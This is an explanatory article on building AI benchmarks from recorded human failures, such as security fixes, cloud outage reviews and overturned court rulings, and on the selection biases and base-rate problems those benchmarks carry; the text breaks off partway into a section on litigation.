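# Building AI evaluation tasks from past human failures: selection, contamination, base rates and deployment risk

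## What it means to test AI on past human mistakes

Researchers and companies often test AI systems on cases that people once got wrong. They take a code change that opened a security hole, a report on a service outage or a ruling that a higher body later reversed, and turn it into a task with a known answer. The scores then help people judge whether an AI system can write secure code, read medical scans or drive a car.

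One such task concerns the password check in Django, a framework for building websites. Checking a password causes a noticeable delay, which reveals information if it occurs for only some usernames. Django's maintainers fixed a flaw of this kind in July 2024. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2024-39329* (2024), attackers could find out which usernames existed by timing login requests for accounts with no usable password. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked an AI agent, a program that can edit files and run commands by itself, to write the password check afresh. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately for accounts with no usable password, so an attacker could again identify real usernames by timing. Tests of this kind take their task from a human mistake and use the human correction as the standard for judging the AI's work.

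### Sampling frame, target population and base rate

Drawing conclusions from such tasks poses the same problem as judging a city's drivers from its crash reports. Suppose the drivers make 10 million left turns in a month, 200 of those turns end in a crash because the driver made a mistake, and the police report every crash. An analyst who works from the reports has a list of 200 cases to draw from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. To learn how people drive, however, the analyst needs a conclusion about all 10 million turns, which are the target population.

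Every driver in the reports crashed, but only one in 50,000 of all turns ended in a crash. That second figure is the base rate, which is how often an error occurs among all cases in the target population. Nobody can calculate it from the reports alone, because they don't count the turns that went well. A neighboring city with 40 million turns and a quarter of the crash rate would also produce 200 reports.

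Road-safety bodies face this problem with automated vehicles. *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, which accompanies crash data from the US regulator NHTSA, states that the summary reports "are not normalized" and may be incomplete. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has urged NHTSA to also require standardized reporting of miles traveled, which would supply the missing count.

A failure-conditioned task set consists of tasks chosen because a person once got them wrong. One example is SusVibes, a test by Zhao and colleagues. Its sampling frame is a collection of more than 20,000 code changes that fixed security flaws, which was filtered down to 186 tasks. The target population might be all the features that programmers will ask AI agents to write next year. The human record for each task contains one failure and no count of the similar features that developers wrote safely.

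Unlike crash reports, which describe the drivers being judged, a test built from past human mistakes uses people's failures to judge an AI system. Drawing a conclusion about the system therefore requires assuming that where people make mistakes has some bearing on where the system does.

### Where the failures come from

Software is a convenient source of past mistakes because programmers keep a history of their work. Each saved change is called a commit, and a vulnerability-fixing commit is one that removes a security flaw. The version just before it still has the flaw. Many fixes also come with a test that the old code fails and the new code passes, and evaluators can use that test to grade an AI system's attempt.

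Incident reports are a second source. Companies that run cloud services publish reviews of their outages, in which the engineers who handled the problem explain its cause and how they responded. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects such reviews from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. It excludes four other services that were considered, three because their reviews had too little detail on causes and remedies, and Amazon's cloud service because it had published only 17. Some of the outages in the collection came from hardware faults rather than human mistakes such as wrong configurations, so only part of it belongs in a failure-conditioned task set as defined here.

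Records from courts and review boards are one source of overturned decisions. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) uses New York and California records of patients who appealed to an independent reviewer after an insurer refused to pay. The AI system reads a description of the refusal and predicts whether the reviewer overturned or upheld it, or answers that the description is insufficient. *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses about 18,000 appeals against rejections by US patent examiners. Both collections include decisions that were upheld, so they contain human successes and are not failure-conditioned. They are still far from a sample of ordinary decisions, because someone thought every one was worth contesting. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) is more selective, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court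 cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one.

The human mistakes used to test AI include missed diagnoses and fatal car crashes. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined what an AI model had marked on the scans of 46 women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. For *replaying real life* (2021), Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own driving system in them.

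### Four forms of task

Test makers can turn a single record into several tests that measure different things and are affected by different biases. With the password flaw, they could ask an AI system to write the check, say whether the existing check has a flaw, fix the flaw, or explain why some logins come back faster than others.

A redo task puts the AI in the situation where a person erred and asks it to do the work. The score is a conditional error rate, meaning how often the system goes wrong on work that a person is known to have got wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that one agent, running on the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code on 57% of their 186 tasks (about 106) and code that was both working and secure on 11.8% (about 22), so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. These tasks cover only features that a developer had already got wrong,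 so the score doesn't measure how the agent does on the far larger body of features that developers wrote safely. Memory can also distort redo scores, since a model may have seen the published fix in training.

A detection task shows the AI a finished piece of work and asks whether it contains an error. It should measure both the share of faulty work that the AI flags and the share of sound work that it flags by mistake, since a reviewer that objects to everything is of little use. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a detection test built from scientific papers that their authors withdrew because of critical errors. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) These papers can be used to measure how many known errors a model finds, but measuring its false alarms also requires sound papers.

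In a repair task, the AI is given faulty work to correct and usually knows that something is wrong. The score measures how well it corrects errors that someone else has found, so it can overstate how well the AI would perform unaided. Suppose a system finds 80% of errors and correctly repairs half of those that a person points out. If the two abilities are independent, it will repair only 40% of errors on its own.

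Models can be much better at finding errors than at correcting them. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on both tasks, using Chinese criminal judgments, some of which contained errors. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error 86% of the time. When it was given the type of error and had to write the correction, its accuracy was 51%.

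In the remaining form, the model has to identify the cause of a failure. In CloudIR-Bench, the model reads a summary of an outage and explains what caused it, and the researchers compare this explanation with the engineers' account. The score therefore measures agreement with the recorded explanation for a failure that is known to have occurred. Hindsight is a typical problem with this form because engineers write their reviews after they know the cause. Some summaries reveal it, so Tran and colleagues had to find and delete the sentences that did so.

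### Why test makers use past failures

The most common argument for these tasks is that they are hard in a way that matters at work. Zhao and colleagues reason that because their tasks come from insecure code that developers really wrote, they represent pitfalls that arise in practice, and success on them reflects progress toward secure code in real use. The claim that the pitfalls arise in practice is fairly convincing. The password request looks routine, nothing in it hints at timing, and a test maker inventing hazards might never have thought of it. The claim about progress needs more support, because it assumes that AI agents have roughly the same pitfalls as developers and that the flaws people found and fixed resemble those they did not. A single mistake is also only modest evidence that a task is hard, since the developer may have been in a hurry and the next ten developers might have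 got it right.

Past failures also have known consequences. Tran and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of downtime during peak sales costs Amazon up to $100 million, and nobody has to explain why a fatal crash matters. Someone who invents a test problem has to argue that failing it would do harm, whereas the record of a real failure includes the harm, or at least a credible route to it. The harm still depends on circumstances, since the same timing flaw would hurt nobody on a website with no users.

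Test makers also need correct answers, and cases that somebody has already settled are useful because expert marking is expensive and experts disagree. The answers in the Supreme Court collection are about as firm as such answers get, because a pair of cases qualifies only if a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling the earlier one. The records behind the collection of withdrawn papers are less detailed. It began with 6,018 candidates, but many authors had written little more than that the paper contained mistakes. Only 2,190 of the comments clearly specified the error, and the final set has 1,225 papers. Even a report that states a cause may be open to interpretation. Two people independently marked the summary, cause and remedy in each CloudIR-Bench report. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was about 0.9 for the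 Microsoft and Google services but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian.

Using past mistakes is also practical because the supply keeps growing. Every newly disclosed software flaw is a potential task, and Zhao and colleagues largely automated their method so that they could keep adding tasks.

### Similar practices

Every test uses a selection from a larger set of possible tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 46.2% had at least some items chosen by a specified rule, while 17.1% had at least some chosen at random. One possible rule is to choose tasks that a person got wrong. Several other ways of choosing tasks look similar but support different conclusions.

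Some test makers put draft questions to existing AI models and keep the ones the models fail. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 draft questions correctly and the test maker keeps only the other 100, the model scores zero on the finished test, although it answered 90% of the draft questions. That zero results from the selection and doesn't show whether people find the questions hard. A failure-conditioned task set selects for human failures instead, so the original performers score zero by construction, while the AI system could get any score.

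Another approach is to plant artificial errors. Li and colleagues made their faulty judgments by altering real ones by hand to introduce six types of error, such as a fine outside the legal limits. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert the errors, which yielded 713 pairs of a scientific paper and a planted mistake. With this method, the test maker knows exactly where each error is, can produce as many as the test needs, and can mix in untouched documents to measure false alarms. But planted errors follow the maker's idea of a mistake, so they are not evidence of which errors people make. A detector that is good at spotting them may be worse at spotting the kind that a paper's own authors missed.

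Randomly sampling ordinary work lets evaluators answer the question that they could not answer from the crash reports. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They note that conversations with an AI system often reach human graders because of a complaint or a flag, and that such cases are usually not a probability sample. To show the effect, they drew samples from conversations in which users had rated every response, making rejected responses about twice as likely to be selected as the rest. The estimate of average satisfaction was biased, and drawing more cases did not correct it. The margins of error shrank around the wrong value, so intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so far less often.

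Doubling the chance of selecting a bad case distorts a sample less than selecting only bad cases. Statisticians can correct for uneven selection by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This correction doesn't work for a failure-conditioned task set, because the cases that people got right had no chance of selection and reweighting the selected tasks cannot account for them.

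Researchers can also start from ordinary work and look for errors in it. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over published AI papers, whether or not they had been withdrawn. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and found that about 83% were real. A set made up entirely of withdrawn papers could not have shown how often the checker's alarms point to real errors.

Finally, developers keep the cases their own system got wrong and rerun them after every change, which programmers call regression testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams that catch problems only once a product is in use, where fixing one failure creates others. Regression testing guards against this, because a pass means that a known fault of the system has not returned. A test built from human failures doesn't provide that assurance, since it may not include any task the system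 was ever likely to get wrong.

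## How a recorded failure becomes a test task

Zhao and colleagues make each SusVibes task by restoring a software project to its state before a security fix, deleting the feature that needed fixing, and asking an AI agent to write it again. Tests based on the real fix then check whether the agent repeated the developer's mistake. Language models do most of the construction, and people check the tests at the end.

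### From a security fix to a feature request

Zhao and colleagues start with two existing collections of vulnerability-fixing commits, ReposVul and MoreFixes, which cover about ten years of open-source software. For each commit they choose, they return to the version of the project immediately before it. In the Django example, that version contains a password-checking function that works but has the timing flaw.

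The flaw comes from the way Django stores passwords. It keeps only a hash, the output of a deliberately slow calculation. At login, it repeats the calculation on what the user typed and compares the results. Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. For these accounts the old function had nothing to compare, so two lines of code made it refuse the login immediately. Refusing an unknown username took longer because Django already ran a dummy calculation for those. The repaired code, in Django's *Fixed CVE-2024-39329*, runs the slow calculation once on a random string before refusing the login.

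To turn this into a task, Zhao and colleagues give an AI agent the flawed version and the fix, and tell it to delete a coherent block of code that covers every line the fix changed. In the Django case, the agent deletes the password-checking function. The agent may only delete code, and it works on the flawed version so that no trace of the fix remains. Across all the tasks, a complete solution has to supply 175 lines of code on average, while the security fix averages about 30, so most of the work is ordinary programming.

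A second agent reads the deleted code and writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. It is told to describe what the feature should do, name any interfaces that the tests rely on, and leave out implementation hints and security considerations. The request in the Django task describes a helper that checks a typed password against a stored hash, but doesn't mention timing.

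The agent writes the request from flawed code, so the request might not cover everything that the fixed code does. Another agent therefore looks for a requirement that justifies each line of the fixed version. If it finds code that goes beyond the request, the process starts again with a larger deletion. This check is meant to prevent unfair tasks, in which the tests check for something that nobody could work out from the request. The judgment is delicate because the request has to justify a security precaution without mentioning security. Django's dummy calculation counts as justified only if one accepts that a competent password check hides which accounts exist. Most security engineers would probably agree, but a language model makes the judgment in this process.

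### Checking that the tests can tell the versions apart

Each task has two sets of tests. The functional tests were already in the project before the fix, and they check that the feature does its job. The security tests are the ones that developers added along with the fix. An average task has about 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests. Zhao and colleagues run both sets on three versions of the project and keep the task only if the results follow this pattern:

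| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Feature with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature with the fix | Pass | Pass |

The tests must fail when the feature is deleted, because otherwise they aren't checking it. The flawed version should fail the security tests, which shows that they detect the historical mistake, and pass the functional tests, which is presumably how the mistake got into the project. The fixed version must pass both sets, or there would be no evidence that a full solution is possible. In the Django example, deleting the function breaks password checking altogether. The old function handles ordinary logins correctly and fails only the new test, and the repaired function passes both sets.

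However, the rule doesn't show whether the tests would accept a secure solution that differs from the developer's. Django's own test, for example, swaps the hashing function for a stand-in and verifies that the password check called it exactly once, with a random string of a particular length. It does this instead of measuring time, which would vary from run to run. That is sensible for Django's maintainers, who know how their fix works, but an agent that evened out the timing by hashing a fixed string would fail this test, even though its code would close the same gap.

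Zhao and colleagues recruited five software engineering experts to check the 200 tasks left at that point for this problem. The experts judged that 6.5% of the security tests checked for the developer's particular implementation instead of the security property. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions, and 49.5% would accept any secure solution. They rewrote tests where they could, and 186 tasks remained.

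The experts' concern appears to have been justified. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that the scores exclude a small set of tasks because their security tests require details an agent is extremely unlikely to guess.

The tests can also be too lenient. Three or four tests aimed at one historical flaw will not detect a different flaw that the agent introduces, so a pass means the agent avoided the recorded mistake, not that the code is secure in general.

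### From 20,000 records to 186 tasks

Fewer than one in a hundred of the original records became a task.

| Stage | Number left | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Records of security fixes | About 20,000 | |
| Python projects | About 2,000 | Software in other languages |
| Candidate fixes | About 450 | Code for Python versions before 3.7, and fixes that came without any change to the tests |
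| Constructed tasks | About 420 | Cases where the agents could not produce a suitable deletion and a matching request |
| Tasks that run | 200 | Projects that the agents could not get running, and tests that broke the pass-and-fail rule |
| Final tasks | 186 | Security tests that remained too closely tied to the developer's own fix |

The largest cut, which keeps only Python projects, is mostly for convenience, and Zhao and colleagues say their method could extend to other languages. The next cut has more effect on what the test measures. It removes every flaw that developers fixed without adding or changing tests, and those flaws may well be the ones that are hard to test for.

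Practical problems with running the constructed tasks then eliminate more than half of them. To run a project's tests, an agent has to work out from the documentation how to install the software, then package the setup so that it works on any machine. This often fails for old or complicated software. At the same stage, Zhao and colleagues delete the project's saved history so that an agent cannot look up how earlier versions of the feature worked.

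The 186 tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of security flaws. That is broad coverage for a test of this kind, although the filters favor projects that have good tests and are easy to install.

### What the agents scored

Zhao and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four models from 2025 in each of three agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, wrote the most working code, scoring 57.0% (11.8% also secure) in the framework SWE-agent. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% (37.4% also secure) on the Endor Labs leaderboard, which Compagna had corrected for answers recalled from training.

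Both percentages are shares of all the tasks, so a model can get a low security score either by writing insecure code or by failing to write working code, and this affects how the models rank. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the best security score in the original experiments, 12.9%, although only 37.1% of its solutions worked. To separate the two abilities, Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on only the tasks where all four produced working code. On these, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for at most about a fifth of the tasks, so the comparison covers at most 37 tasks in any one framework, and they are probably the easier ones.

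The feature requests don't mention security, but in the main experiments Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents a general reminder to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. The scores therefore describe agents that were told to be careful, and a user who doesn't think to add such a reminder might get worse results.

A more specific warning, which named the exact type of weakness at stake in each task, helped only a little. The share of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly.

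### Starting from the commit that introduced the flaw

A flaw may stay in a project for years before anyone repairs it, so the version just before the fix is often not the one in which the developer made the mistake. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, criticize SusVibes on this ground. They want to know whether an agent also writes insecure code in the situation where the developer did, and they argue that this requires going back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability.

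The starting point matters because a later version of the project may contain code, tests and precautions that the developer never had. For example, Django runs a dummy calculation for unknown usernames to address a similar timing leak, which its developers had discussed in a Django bug report (2013). The code comments in the 2024 fix refer to that report. An agent that works on the 2024 version can read this precaution and apply the same idea to accounts without a usable password, but a developer who wrote a password check before 2013 did not have this example to copy. A later version can also make the task harder, since there is usually more code to understand.

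The agent's assignment may also differ from the developer's. A developer can introduce a flaw through a small change to an existing function, perhaps while working on something else, but a SusVibes agent has to write the whole missing feature from a description that a language model generated afterward.

Finding the original commit is difficult because public records of a flaw usually don't identify it. Chen and colleagues began with 4,993 flaws in C and C++ software, taken from OSS-Fuzz and ARVO. For each flaw, these sources provide a program that triggers it, so a researcher can test whether a given version of the software is vulnerable.

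Chen and colleagues first used an algorithm that took the lines changed by the fix and searched the project's history for earlier commits that might have introduced the flaw. This is quick but unreliable, since the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it up. It produced usable candidates for 1,632 flaws. They then ran the triggering program to check the candidates, accepting one only if the program triggered the flaw in the candidate version but not in the version immediately before it or in the version with the fix. Only 254 flaws had a candidate that passed.

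Of these, 232 had functional tests and security checks that worked. The researchers then removed tasks that were too complex, tasks whose requests gave away part of the developer's code or hinted at security, and tasks whose test results they could not read reliably. That left 105 tasks, about 2% of the original collection.

In each task, the agent receives the project as it was just before the developer introduced the flaw. A language model writes the request using material from around the original commit, such as the developer's message and the change itself. The agent's code counts as working only if it behaves the same as the developer's on all the project's tests. Running the program that triggers the flaw then shows whether the agent has repeated the developer's mistake.

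Chen and colleagues also look for new mistakes, which SusVibes doesn't do. They run Semgrep, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, and count a solution as secure only if the scan produces no new warnings. When they examined 120 flagged solutions by hand, they judged about half harmless, 39% risky under certain conditions and 11% truly vulnerable. The warnings have little effect on the scores, however, because only about 5% of all the agents' attempts were working solutions that failed solely because of a warning.

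SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, did best, producing working and secure code on 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%). With so few tasks, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 17% to 33%.

About half of this agent's working solutions were secure, compared with about a fifth for Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes. The difference can't be credited to the starting point, because the models, programming languages and security checks also differ. SecureVibeBench also covers only errors in how programs handle memory, while SusVibes includes many other kinds of flaw.

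The better starting point depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether AI agents repeat human mistakes should prefer SecureVibeBench, which is closer to a redo task because it reconstructs the situation in which the person erred. The SusVibes approach seems reasonable for finding out how securely agents write risky features in mature projects. It also takes much less work per task, because nobody has to trace the flaw to its origin.

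### Incident reports: comparing explanations

Software flaws are unusual because a computer can check the answer. For most other recorded failures, test makers need a substitute for the security test, and it is usually weaker.

Tran and colleagues built CloudIR-Bench by downloading outage reviews from the providers' public status pages. They removed duplicates, which are common because one fault can affect several services and generate a report for each. They then used a keyword search to discard reports unlikely to give a cause or a remedy, and read the rest. This left 950 reports, of which 911 include a cause and 832 a remedy. Another model condenses each outage description into a short summary. The model under test receives this summary and the report's title, and must name the cause and propose a remedy.

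One of the reports concerns a Gmail outage in April 2022. Email arrived late around the world, and Google's systems rejected some incoming messages with a request to try again later. According to the engineers, a configuration change meant to improve performance disrupted Gmail's traffic management, and they solved the problem by reversing the change. A model given only the symptoms has little evidence of the cause, since many different faults could delay email. The engineers had access to internal data and knew what had changed that day. Low scores on this test may therefore reflect missing information as much as poor reasoning.

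Tran and colleagues compare the model's text with the engineers' text rather than run a security test. Three of their four similarity measures count matching words and phrases, and the fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare meanings. No one can rerun the outage to see whether a proposed cause would have produced it.

Similarity is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. In July 2022, customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests. Engineers traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that distributes traffic among servers. A model blamed an unspecified problem with a "backend service, API, or database" and still got a high similarity score. Tran and colleagues point out that engineers often restate the symptom before giving the cause, as in "uploads failed because of a configuration change." A model can match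 the first half of such a sentence by repeating the symptom it was given, even if it gets the cause wrong.

The researchers also checked by hand 375 causes proposed by three models, including GPT-4.1 from 2025. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and seven of those matched the engineers' account precisely. Yet the average BERTScore for proposed causes was between about 77 and 82 out of 100 for every model and every provider. A reader could easily mistake that score for a percentage of correct answers.

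SusVibes guards against this kind of problem by requiring that the flawed version fail the security tests. CloudIR-Bench has no equivalent check that wrong explanations score lower than right ones. A test maker could add one by writing a plausible but false cause for each outage and keeping only the reports where the false cause scores lower than the true one.

### Appeals: using the higher court's ruling

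When a court overturns an earlier decision, its ruling can serve as the answer to the test task. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs 10,000 Chinese civil judgments, in disputes ranging from private loans to traffic accidents, with the rulings on appeal. Appeal rulings include the case number of the original judgment, so a program could match the two documents. The program labeled a case as upheld if the ruling contained the standard phrases for dismissing an appeal and upholding the original judgment, and as reversed otherwise.

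The reasons for a reversal are harder to extract. When fixed rules failed to extract them, a language model read the ruling ten times, and people reviewed the case if the model's answers were inconsistent. Three legal experts later checked 500 of the 10,000 pairs and found more than 99% of those 500 accurate.

In the task closest to SusVibes, the model under test reads the original judgment and the appealing party's demands, then predicts the grounds, if any, on which the higher court reversed the decision, such as a mistake about the facts or a misapplication of the law. This is a detection task, with the higher court's ruling and reasons in place of the security test. They carry legal authority, but unlike a software test, they can't be rerun on a different answer.

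In 4,519 of the 10,000 cases, the parties submitted new information on appeal, so the first court may have decided correctly on the evidence it had. Huang and colleagues handle these cases separately and give the model the facts that the appeal court considered. They score predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the true grounds for reversal and names few false ones. Among 20 models available by spring 2025, the best score was 44.6 without new information and 57.4 with it.

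Huang and colleagues included equal numbers of reversed and upheld judgments, so the collection can also reveal false alarms. Real appeals are far less evenly split. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites court statistics showing that Chinese appeal courts changed only about 10% to 11% of the decisions they reviewed from 2021 to 2023.

Yang and colleagues kept close to that rate. They searched 4.7 million court documents and found 7,351 usable pairs, of which 10.7% were reversals. Many cases dropped out because nobody appealed, the parties settled or withdrew, or the documents were incomplete. The model has to draft the appeal court's judgment from the original decision and any new facts. The researchers also measure how often it predicts the right outcome.

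The mix of cases strongly affects what an accuracy figure means. A program that always answered "upheld" would be right half the time on AppealCase and 89.3% of the time on the full AppellateGen collection. Yang and colleagues report a best accuracy of 67.2% for predicting the outcome, from a system that divides the work among several AI agents.

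## Which human failures get recorded

Zhao and colleagues started with about 20,000 security fixes, but developers have made many more security mistakes than that. Some remain unnoticed, and people fixed others without telling anyone. This selection happens before anyone builds a test, and it determines which kinds of human error the test can contain.

### From error to task

A mistake has to pass through several steps to become a test task. Someone makes the error, and someone, often a different person, notices and reports it. Somebody then has to correct it and write down enough detail for others to reuse. Finally, there must be a way to check whether a new attempt repeats the error. The chance that a piece of work ends up as a task is the product of the chances of these steps:

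P(included) = P(error) × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(corrected) × P(documented) × P(testable)

Each probability after the first applies only to errors that passed all the earlier steps. For example, P(reported) is the share of noticed errors that someone reports.

Suppose a group of developers makes 1,000 security mistakes. Of these, 200 make a program crash and 800 quietly leak information, as Django's timing flaw did. People notice 90% of the crashing mistakes but only 5% of the leaks. Once noticed, both kinds are equally likely to pass each later step toward being recorded, so the example shows the effect of noticing alone.

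| Step | Crashing mistakes left | Leaks left |
|---|---|---|
| Error made | 200 | 800 |
| Noticed (90% and 5%) | 180 | 40 |
| Reported (50%) | 90 | 20 |
| Corrected (80%) | 72 | 16 |
| Documented (50%) | 36 | 8 |
| Testable (50%) | 18 | 4 |

Crashing mistakes are 20% of the errors but 82% of the tasks. The later steps shrink the test without changing this mix because here both kinds of error are equally likely to pass them. In practice the pass rates probably differ, and small differences compound over several steps. If a leak were 70% as likely as a crashing mistake to pass each of the four later steps, about one leak would remain, and crashing mistakes would make up 95% of the test.

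The mix of mistakes affects the score. An AI system that avoids 90% of the crashing mistakes and 30% of the leaks would score 79% on the 22 tasks in the table. If the tasks came evenly from all 1,000 mistakes, the same system would score 42%.

Weighting could correct this by counting each leak 18 times as much as each crashing mistake, since a leak is one-eighteenth as likely to become a task. But for real software nobody knows the equivalent of the 5%, because calculating it requires counting the leaks that no one has noticed.

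### Software flaws

Public databases of security flaws grow as people find flaws and disclose them. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), whose entries underlie the collections that Zhao and colleagues used. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, explain how a flaw gets into such a database, drawing on their experience of maintaining two of them. A researcher chooses software to examine and looks for the flaws that their skills and tools can find. The researcher may not publish what turns up. The database's staff can't monitor every source, so they may miss the publication, and they may reject it if they do see it.

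Christey and Martin divide the resulting distortions into four types. Selection bias comes from what researchers examine and which sources the staff follow. Publication bias comes from what researchers choose to make public. Measurement bias covers mistakes in analyzing a flaw, such as routinely giving vaguely described flaws the worst possible severity rating. Abstraction bias, a term they coined, covers differences in counting. One database may give ten flaws a single entry while another gives them ten. If a test maker turns each entry into a task, the number of entries determines how much those flaws count in the score.

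A single researcher can raise or lower the number of flaws that get recorded. According to Christey and Martin, one researcher with a simple search method caused a spike in August 2008 in reports of symlink flaws, which let an attacker use a planted link to redirect a program to the wrong file. There is no reason to think that programmers had started making this mistake more often. Conversely, a researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems began keeping the details private to give a new business an advantage. A column published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, warns against concluding from a growing number of CVE entries that security is getting worse.

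Flaws also take time to surface. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimates that flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, ranging from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being fixed in the coming year doesn't depend on its age. If the average lifetime is four years, developers would fix 22% of flaws within a year of introducing them and 63% within four years. A test built today therefore includes few of last year's mistakes and may reveal little about the errors developers make with current tools.

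Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant differences in lifetime between types of flaw within the same project. This is only weak evidence against the idea that certain types are much harder to notice, because researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone has found it. If people found a few leaks quickly and never found the rest, the measured lifetime of leaks would be short.

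Some security flaws go unrecorded because developers fix them without labeling the change as a security fix in the project's history. A developer may not realize that attackers could have used the bug, or may describe the change vaguely to avoid alerting them. Labeling policy can greatly affect how many flaws are recorded. In 2024 the Linux kernel's developers took over assigning CVE entries for their own code and began giving one to almost any bug fix with possible security consequences. The number of kernel entries rose from hundreds a year to thousands, mostly because of the new policy.

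Automated searching favors particular flaws too. Chen and colleagues took theirs from archives of flaws found by fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes or warnings from memory-checking tools. Fuzzing is very good at finding memory errors, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it, because a tool can detect them without any information about what the software is for. It would not normally find Django's timing flaw, because the login page gave the correct answer every time and recognizing the problem required knowing that usernames should stay secret. So fuzzing archives are full of memory errors, however common other mistakes are.

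### Voluntary incident reports

Aviation has one of the world's largest collections of reported mistakes. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can confidentially describe anything they think compromised safety. NASA runs the system and received 106,087 reports in 2023. The FAA, the aviation regulator that funds the system, advises against using the reports to estimate how common different events are or whether they are increasing. Some people have never heard of the system, some groups within aviation are more motivated to report than others, and how serious an incident seemed affects whether people report it.

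One motive for reporting is protection from punishment. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licenses for an accidental rule violation if they report it within ten days and meet certain other conditions. The incentive is strongest when a pilot has broken a rule and someone else has seen it. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a pilot recalls an instructor warning pilots to have their report forms ready because a local control tower was accusing someone of a violation every week. The same pilot had once nearly entered that airport's airspace without permission, after a controller turned down the radio volume and missed the calls. The pilot avoided the violation by circling and didn't file a report.

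Reports can also become more common because reporting gets easier. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, air traffic controllers had supplied about 1% of the reports that ASRS received each year. After they got a new reporting program that shared its reports with ASRS, they supplied about 10% in 2010 and 2011. Anyone who used the reports to measure controllers' mistakes would have seen a large increase.

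ASRS staff then select among the reports. They screen every report and combine those about the same event, but according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. NASA doesn't verify the reports. If a third of a year's entries concerned altitude errors, that share would reflect what people chose to report and what analysts chose to keep, as well as what happened in the air.

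Measuring how often events occur requires starting from a sample of flights or pilots instead of from filed reports. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes the ideal sampling frame as a list of every flight leg (a takeoff and landing). Sampling from such a list was impractical, so NASA's researchers sampled pilots and asked them about all the events they had experienced in a recent period. Pilots can forget or misremember events, but this method doesn't depend on their deciding to file a report.

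The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) consists largely of near misses and other incidents without serious harm, because its staff forward any report about an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Luck often determines whether a mistake causes an accident, and therefore which record it enters. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the ground on the same approach, but according to NASA, only people within the company learned of it. The crash led to a national inquiry, and the government set up ASRS in 1976. A test built from 1974 accident reports would include the TWA crew's mistake but omit the United crew's near miss.

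Media attention probably has a similar effect on the outage reviews in CloudIR-Bench. A configuration error that takes down a popular service at midday attracts complaints and news coverage, which give the company a reason to explain the outage publicly. If an engineer makes the same error at night and reverses it within two minutes, the company may write no more than an internal note. Published reviews therefore probably overrepresent errors that were hard to reverse or happened at a busy time.

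Voluntary reports are still useful to test makers who want realistic situations rather than frequencies. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* emphasizes that these reports can reveal why a person made a mistake, which a count of accidents cannot do. The FAA also considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

### Which disputes reach a decision

Overturned decisions come from disputes that someone chose to pursue. Economists have studied this choice mostly in lawsuits, where the two sides usually settle before a judge or jury decides. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives a simple account of which cases go to trial.

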